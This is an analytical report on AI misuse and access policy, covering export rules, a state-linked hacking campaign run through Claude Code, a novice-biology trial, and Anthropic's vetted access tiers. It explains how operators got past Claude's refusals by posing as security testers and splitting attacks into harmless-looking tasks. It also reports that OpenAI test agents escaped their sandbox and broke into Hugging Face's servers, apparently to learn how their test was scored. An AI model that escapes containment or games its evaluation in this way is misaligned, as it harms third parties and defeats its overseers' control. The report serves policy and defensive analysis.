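BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but did not formally repeal it for another 18 months. In the meantime, the administration promoted exports. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes a scheme, launched in October 2025, to select complete packages of American AI technology and market them abroad. US development and export-finance agencies also started programmes to help developing countries pay for such imports, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. Unlike lifting a cap, this financing addresses the shortage of money, but it also ties borrowers to American suppliers.

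A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed the 2025 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule abolished the worldwide licence requirement, the control on weights, the small-order exemption and validated status for data centres. Export law therefore no longer has a general control on the weights of advanced closed models, although the government had used export controls against two named models in June 2026.

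The new rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country more than 12 million units of processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 processors. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies that export rules did not cover renting out computing power.

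A data centre with only 500 such processors could not exceed the threshold unless it pooled them with another site, but it may still have to do the paperwork, because exporters must collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a data centre doesn't provide enough information, this counts as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. A small operator without a compliance department could lose a sale this way even if it had no Chinese customers.

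The rule also requires licences for advanced processors sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. The United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement, with an exception for approved companies. Most of the old middle group is better off, since it has neither a cap nor a general licence requirement. But small buyers in the five named countries are probably worse off than they would have been under the Biden rule. A Brazilian university that wanted 100 data-centre processors would have needed only a certificate in 2025, and now appears to need a licence. An American cloud company building in São Paulo is exempt if its supplier files the required reports. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so universities and start-ups can still ask for a small-order exemption.

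## What attackers and novices have done with available models

The US government restricted chips and model weights because it expected some people who obtained them to do harm. By 2025 there was some direct evidence of what such people do with AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was publishing accounts of hackers it had found among its users, and researchers had run a laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices with biological work. The hackers did real damage, but the best-documented cases involve closed models, whose developers can monitor use. The novices gained little, though the trial was too small to rule out a larger effect.

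### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed someone using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

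Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The estimate covers the attacks but not the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people first had to build the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part. The operators also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included invented findings or login details that did not work. Even so, Klein thought the same work would have needed a team of about ten people without Claude.

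Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of request. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Real security firms make very similar requests every day. A filter strict enough to stop GTG-1002 at the start would probably have blocked many of those firms too, including small ones with no special arrangement with Anthropic.

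The volume and persistence of the activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks. Keeping the model closed did not prevent the misuse, and some intrusions succeeded before Anthropic understood what was happening. But it let the company block the accounts it found and warn victims, which no developer could have done through the model if the group had been running downloaded weights.

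### What outside researchers doubted

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the attackers had used standard techniques that defenders could already detect, and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, other possible victims could not check whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and laboratories that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helps large firms more than small ones, which are less likely to have such agreements.

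Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with ordinary tools. This is again the question of marginal risk, and Anthropic's report resolves only part of it. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the attackers' high success rate with prompts. He said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that he refused to believe they could make the models do things that nobody else could.

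Others questioned Anthropic's motives. When Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Both companies had an interest in how people read the story, since Anthropic sells closed models and could gain from rules against open ones, while Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open weights. But the story was not obviously flattering to Anthropic, because the hackers had used its own guarded product.

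Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, questioned why a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could have run a private model out of sight of American companies. She suspected that the hackers wanted to be noticed. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work. The International AI Safety Report (2025) estimated in a November update that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and a group in a hurry might have accepted some risk of exposure to use a model several months ahead.

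Murray also stressed the low success rate. If "a handful" means four or five, about 85% of the attempts failed. But Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that failure matters less when attempts are cheap. If a criminal gang pays a skilled person $20,000 to attack one company, and half of these attacks work, each success costs $40,000. If an automated attempt costs $500 and works one time in 20, each success costs $10,000, and the gang can try many more companies. The argument is weaker for spies, who usually want information from a particular ministry and can't make up for a failure there by breaking into a random business.

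### How the method spread

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), supports the concern about attacks that require few resources. Anthropic says that every type of attacker it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. Free software now provides much of the structure that Klein described as the hardest thing to build. The company concludes that a lone operator can run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

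One operation, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

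Some of these attackers also avoided the checks that a closed model makes possible. During several intrusions, criminals stole their victims' keys for paid AI services, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting customers doesn't stop someone using a vetted customer's account. Closing the account stops the attacker but also cuts off the victim's access.

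Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how common serious misuse is. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader set. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, were used to make offensive tools such as malware. Not all of the users were experts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware written with AI.

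Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The company credits its safeguards for at least part of this. Those models were also newer, and Anthropic had limited who could use some of them, so attackers had less opportunity to misuse them.

### The evidence on open weights

Nobody can produce a similar list of banned accounts for open-weight models, because people who download a model don't need an account. A downloaded model's safeguards are easy to remove, so attackers could misuse it, but that ease doesn't measure how much misuse has happened.

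The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs. But general-purpose AI includes both open and closed models, so these findings don't show how much of the activity depends on published weights. The evidence on that question is clearer for the faked sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues studied.

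More misuse of closed models comes to light partly because someone monitors their use, so Anthropic's reports don't establish that closed models are more dangerous. If GTG-1002 had used an open model on its own machines, the victims' security staff would have been the first people able to notice, and the public might never have learned that AI was involved.

The advantage of watching attackers also shrinks as open models improve. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year, so they should roughly match the Claude of September 2025 by the autumn of 2026. A careful group content with year-old abilities could then work unobserved. Developers of closed models would still see attackers who wanted the newest abilities, which defenders know least about.

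AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help is also changing quickly. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the 2026 safety report's judgement that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because models lose track of long operations and fail to recover from simple errors. That was in February, before the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks. By July, AI agents had carried out a long attack on a real company without anyone telling them to.

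### A break-in by a model nobody had released

AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible, and its agents escaped their isolated test environment and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

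The damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. But withholding the model did not protect Hugging Face, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The simple rule for release counts only the risk that release adds, so it leaves out this kind of accident. A developer has to secure a dangerous model from the first day of testing, whatever it later decides about access.

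Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open model from China, for their investigation, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and vet in advance a model that they can run themselves, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data off other companies' servers. A small firm can follow that advice only if somebody publishes a capable model and the firm can afford the hardware.

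### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons are the other main reason for withholding models, and researchers have run a controlled experiment on this risk. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

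The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Very few did in either group.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

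The main outcome differed by only one person, which chance could easily explain. The gap in cell growing was larger but narrowly missed statistical significance. It reached significance among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, though that comparison is less reliable because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment. Participants with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

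Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing novices' chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

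That range is too wide to settle a decision about release. In the earlier invented example, full release was better than withholding only if it added less than 0.5 percentage points of risk. If novices had a 1% chance of causing the harm with the internet alone, and AI changed that chance in the same proportion as in the trial, release would add 0.32 points at the central estimate and 1.35 points at the upper end of the interval. Release would be better in the first case and withholding in the second.

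The trial is still useful evidence against the strong claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. These models scored well on written biology tests, yet they often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. More practised users might have benefited more from the models.

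Several features of the experiment affect how far the result applies. The providers' safety classifiers were off, so participants used models with fewer safeguards than the public usually gets. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they didn't ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

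The trial's largest limitation is the age of its models. The newest came out in August 2025, when the trial was almost over, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

Restricting models because of this kind of uplift would also affect people who want the uplift for good reasons. A small university laboratory would welcome a student who learns to grow cells six days sooner, and that student may have no expert nearby to ask instead of a model.

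### Undetected misuse and missing comparisons

Anthropic's 832 bans include only the abusers it caught. There were 1,040 abusers in total if the company catches four out of five, and more than 16,000 if it catches one in 20. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection, and nobody outside the company has the data to tell which. Anthropic also sees only how people use Claude, so it misses whatever the same people do with other companies' models or with open ones.

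Propaganda is even harder to detect. Inside Privacy notes that the 2026 safety report found little evidence of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale, but also that such content is hard to identify. As with GPT-2, a lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because investigators would probably miss most of them.

The laboratory trial had a comparison group, but the hacking cases do not, so it is harder to tell what the attackers could have done without the model. Klein's figure of ten people is the nearest thing to an estimate of what GTG-1002 would have needed without Claude. A government can hire ten hackers, so withholding the model might have made the campaign slower and more expensive without stopping it. The ransomware seller with basic coding skills probably had no such alternative, and may have been unable to commit the crime without the model. The effect of account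 bans is also hard to judge, because Anthropic can see that a banned account is inactive but not whether its owner has given up or continued with a downloaded open model.

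## Claude Mythos Preview and access for selected partners

Account bans stop people who have already misused a model. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to act earlier by keeping its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, off the market. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair software flaws before criminals or hostile states had a comparable model. Anthropic has since added an application process open to small firms and individuals, but it still decides who is accepted.

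### Why defenders went first

Most large programs contain mistakes that let an intruder do something the owner never intended, such as read private files. A model that finds these mistakes is as useful to the intruder as to the owner. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of flaws that Mythos Preview found. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video tool FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers of both programs fixed the flaws before Anthropic described them.

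If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone at once, software owners and attackers would have started searching for flaws on the same day. An attacker can use a flaw immediately, but the owner has to write a fix, test it, release it and wait for customers to install it. Early access gives owners some time for this work, but not much. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

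The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. The model completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. But even a 30% success rate is worrying when an attacker can easily try again. The simulation did not test how the model would do against a company whose staff notice the attack and respond.

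Anthropic had better evidence for restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2, because Mythos Preview had already found real flaws in widely used software. Willison, an independent developer without access, thought the coming wave of vulnerabilities might justify a huge investment of time and money. But he also said Anthropic's lack of plans for a general release was bad news for people outside the trusted group.

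### Who was admitted

The outside partners named at the launch were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. The announcement gives no selection criteria beyond that description.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to a Mythos model | How they got it |
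|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic selected them |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries | Anthropic selected them |
| 6 October | Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers who pass its checks | They apply for one of three tiers |
| 9 November | Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan, through a code-scanning product | They need no separate vetting |

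Anthropic explained its June choices more fully. Many of the new organisations supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, and Anthropic judged that a successful attack on the software of any of them could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations by how many people an attack could affect is sensible when places are scarce, because fixing software that 100 million people depend on protects more people than fixing a local clinic's booking system. But this test also excludes almost every small developer, including trustworthy ones.

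Much of the software that large companies use comes from open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview but only $4 million in cash. Of the cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, again in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Volunteers can use credits to find flaws and draft repairs, but credits don't pay them for the time they spend checking the results.

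### Governments and firms outside the United States

*Cut Off*, Leicht's essay on access to frontier AI, describes how companies in allied countries found only American companies on the list of partners when Anthropic announced the programme. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access. By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had been promised or given it.

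SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the new members included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. If ENISA joined with the June group, it waited eight weeks longer than the American launch partners. Anthropic's June announcement does not name the 15 or more countries, so a bank in India, for example, could not tell from it whether any Indian organisation was included.

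Foreign access to later versions seems to have narrowed. A US government order took Mythos 5 offline in June. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that until October only some verified American organisations could use its successor, Mythos 5.1. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, describes the same restriction in September, though neither source is official.

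The October tiers opened Mythos 5.1 to a wider group of applicants. Anthropic works with the US government to review every applicant for the least restricted tier, which covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids. A European grid operator that wanted this tier would need to satisfy both a foreign company and a foreign government. However, Anthropic expects most such operators to need only the basic defensive tier.

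Leicht expects the US to use this influence for other purposes, such as winning concessions in trade talks. He also suggests that an American intelligence agency might want to exploit a flaw before its owner could repair it. These are predictions about motives, and he gives no example involving access to an AI model. If he were right, though, a country without a frontier developer would have little protection.

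### What the partners found and fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Companies rated more than 33,000 of these vulnerabilities as critical or high severity. Over 9,300 fixes have been released so far, for about 7% of the flaws found, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

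The figures for partners' systems are rough. They come from 33 reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the organisations sorted their findings differently. Anthropic expects the real total to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but outsiders cannot check this because the systems are private.

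Outsiders can more easily check the results for open-source software because Anthropic keeps a public record of its reports. The record shows far more discoveries than repairs.

| Month in 2026 | Findings | Repairs recorded |
|---|---|---|
| June | Over 23,000 | 75, counting only critical and high-severity flaws |
| September | 26,153 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 217 |

The June figures come from SecurityWeek and the September ones from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). For November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but recorded only 15 more repairs. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability information, but it worked from Anthropic's own record.

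Only 0.6% of the findings have been repaired, but this is a harsh measure because most of the findings appear to be unverified. If the 5,500 verified flaws are the right base, the share is about 4%, which is still low. Poor reports also add to developers' work. The developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

VulnCheck traced 442 flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have used only two of them. The repairs may have arrived in time, or most of the flaws may not have been worth attacking.

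Anthropic acknowledged in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May. VulnCheck estimated that clearing the backlog at that pace would take about 2.4 years. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up in less than half that time, so the head start was probably too short for open-source software. More money for maintainers might have prevented more harm than having another hundred organisations search for flaws.

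Companies with enough engineers to act on the results did better. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on Firefox throughout the year. A senior Mozilla engineer said that each round of scanning left fewer and subtler bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, so the earlier rounds had missed many bugs.

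### How exposed small firms remain

A small firm can benefit from Glasswing without being a member because it receives the fixes that Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla make. By November 2026, Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes that year, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) credits AI tools in general for the increase, so Mythos accounts for only part of it.

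The firm is protected only if it installs the fixes quickly. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of the flaws being added to the public catalogue. Baines does not connect these flaws to Mythos, but a clinic without technical staff would have had just as little time to install the fixes if a Glasswing partner had found them.

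Partners have no reason to search for flaws in code that a small firm wrote itself. From April to October, the firm could search its own code only with weaker models, while a criminal might obtain a stronger one. The weaker models were still useful. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, ran on the public model Opus 4.8, and customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop.

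Limiting access to one model doesn't keep software flaws secret. The team behind OpenSSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers, has seen AI tools find several bugs that another researcher then discovered independently. It now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up. Small firms without access to the best models therefore can't assume nobody else will find their bugs.

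### The objections to private gatekeepers

Anthropic's decisions about access also influence which security companies succeed, though Anthropic may not intend this. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported that ArmorCode, a security vendor, joined Anthropic's separate programme for vetted security teams in August. Approved vendors can find flaws that their rivals miss and can advertise Anthropic's approval to customers.

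Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, argues that firms like Anthropic should not have this power at all. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but says safety also depends on outsiders finding mistakes, as it does in medicine and aviation. Universities produced many of the ideas behind these models but can barely get access to the best ones, so researchers must join a few secretive companies or work on weaker systems.

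His argument is strongest for research on the models themselves, since a company has little reason to help outsiders find its faults. It is weaker as a case against Glasswing's first months, because the flaws were real and had not yet been fixed. He does not explain how a more democratic process could have chosen 50 organisations within a few weeks.

Leicht thinks that access would be limited even without the security concerns. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but every new user of a frontier model needs processors that could serve somebody else. Developers are short of processors, so they have less reason to seek small customers or enter new countries. He argues that the newest model keeps getting more expensive and that a defender needs the newest one, so the common reply that computing costs fall quickly holds only for last year's abilities.

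Prices have not followed his prediction so far. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced prices of $8 and $40 for a stronger model. But a lower price does not show that processors are plentiful. Vetting also costs about the same whatever the customer's size, which gives a developer another reason to prefer large customers.

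Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It said it was not serving them immediately because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work and that defenders need more than those models allow. The new tiers address the complaint that there was no way to apply, but Anthropic still both sells access and decides who gets it.

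### OpenAI's two levels of access

OpenAI also gives trusted users more access. It verifies developers' identities, and its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets vetted users do security work that the ordinary service blocks. In June, Axios described this as a two-tier system similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.5-cyber, a model reportedly comparable to Mythos, through an initiative called Daybreak. Leicht took this as evidence that Anthropic's caution was not a one-off.

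The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group gets more access. A small developer can therefore use Astra to write software or analyse documents without joining any programme. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, even for work unrelated to security. Anthropic later moved to a design similar to OpenAI's, selling one underlying model as Fable, with strict filters, and as Mythos, with fewer filters. Ordinary users lose much less under this design than when the whole model is withheld, provided the filters can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

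A small firm with permission to use a powerful model still could not afford a large search for security flaws. In October OpenAI used an unreleased cyber model to look for flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. According to Hackaday, the search cost about $1.2 million and produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. It would cost a small firm far less to search its own program.

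### How a two-person firm would apply

Suppose two partners run a penetration testing firm, which tests clients' security by attacking their networks with permission. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires the firm to have a paid account. One partner applies online for both of them.

| Approval | What it allows | What the firm must provide | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
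| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Photo identification, business registration, a description of its work and basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing | At least a year in business, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference | Two weeks, but currently longer |
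| Client work | Using an approved tier to serve customers | A description of the service, a security contact and a company officer who signs off | About one week |

Defense Access would not be enough for this firm. Anthropic tested its Opus 5.5 model at each access level on 10 challenges requiring a multistage attack, with five attempts per challenge. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

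The model's success rate without any safeguards was 67.6%, almost the same as under Red Team Access. Anthropic therefore relies mostly on vetting, monitoring and account security once it has approved a penetration tester. This is why the tier has additional requirements, including background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. These requirements are a considerable burden for a two-person company, though they are routine for a bank.

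Both partners in a two-person firm would need certificates in offensive security, because the firm must have two certified people. The firm could avoid the special requirements for small firms if it had one stronger proof in its own name, such as recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Two experts who started a company six months ago and had no such credit would fail, however good they were. Applying as individuals would not help, since Anthropic gives individuals only Defense Access. By contrast, Project Glasswing's existing members moved into the top tier without new approval for the models they already used.

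If Anthropic met its targets, the firm would wait about three weeks before it could use Red Team Access for a client, because approval for client work comes after approval for the firm's own use. The firm would have Defense Access in the meantime if it qualified. The client could see only finished work that the firm's staff had reviewed. It could not prompt the model or read its raw answers.

An earlier version of Anthropic's help page described the programme as free, so the main charge is for using the model. A job with 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $1,200 at Mythos 5.2's November price, compared with $3,750 at Mythos Preview's April price.

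The firm may find data retention harder to accept than the price. Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and its exemption for customers with special agreements covers only internal work. A client might refuse to have details of its weaknesses stored on another company's servers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but had not made this generally available by early December. From 15 December, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer allows long-lived API keys. These rules make stolen credentials less useful but give a small firm more to set up.

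If Anthropic rejects the firm's application, the firm can reapply after seven days with better evidence. The rules describe no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A large company could switch its testers to other work during a dispute, but a two-person firm might have to cancel its contracts.

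### Proposals for fairer vetting

Publishing the required documents has already made the lower tiers fairer than the invitations were. The top tier is less clear, because applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic sets no target for how long a decision should take. If Anthropic also published how many applicants it refuses and how long they wait, by size and country, outsiders could see whether small or foreign firms fare worse than otherwise similar large American ones.

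Toh and Jain would go further and have an independent body set the rules instead of developers. It would publish the criteria, the evidence for each tier and the conditions of access, much as a standards organisation does for internet protocols. They prefer this to letting developers set their own tiers, which is quick but has no independent check, and to setting tiers by law, which has more authority but is slow and imprecise. Anthropic made a related suggestion in April, writing that an independent third-party body might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing.

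If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted a certificate from one outside body, a two-person firm would only have to submit its documents once. The certificate would need to expire and cover a limited set of uses, because a mistaken approval would give access to several models at once. The body could also hear appeals, which would be more credible than having the company that refused an applicant review its own decision. It would still need a faster procedure for emergencies, since a hospital under cyberattack couldn't wait for a normal review.

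Researchers need a separate way to get access. Toh and Jain propose guaranteeing it, in both of their upper tiers, for auditors and people who test models' safeguards. Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would give university scientists computing power and access to the best models, though he concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would help researchers whose main obstacle is money, while guaranteed access would help those whose findings might embarrass a developer.

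Leicht proposes that allied countries offer American data centres cheap electricity or other favourable terms in return for a contract that guarantees access to frontier models. If the companies broke the contract, they would lose power for buildings they had already paid for. This gives a country with spare electricity some leverage over its suppliers, though a country that already has power cuts would have little to offer.

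## Claude Fable 5 and the cost of wide filters

Anthropic offers the same model in two forms. Approved partners get Mythos, and people outside its vetting programmes can use Fable, which is more heavily filtered. The first version of Fable, Claude Fable 5, went on general sale on 9 June 2026, alongside the release of Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's filters stop it from answering in several fields. They also blocked a lot of harmless work, and for the first two days Anthropic hid one of the filters from the people it affected.

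### How a request reaches the weaker model

Fable's filters are safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the cybersecurity classifier works. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If it finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a second language model, and both verdicts determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by automated systems, giving extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

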